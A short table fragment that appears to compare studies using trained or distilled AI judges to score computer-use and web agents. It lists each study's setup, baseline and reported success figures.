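| Wang and colleagues | Recording and live computer; trained 4B judge | The same judge before training | 132 against 128 of 280 tasks | Difference small enough to be chance |
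| *OpenWebRL* | Whole trajectory; distilled 8B judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | 68.3% against 68.4% | Other VLMs scored the tests |
| Yong and colleagues | Progress between two images; Nova Pro | Simulator's success signal alone | Up to 5 points better, or 10 on unfamiliar tasks | True success signal kept; separate confidence bonus |
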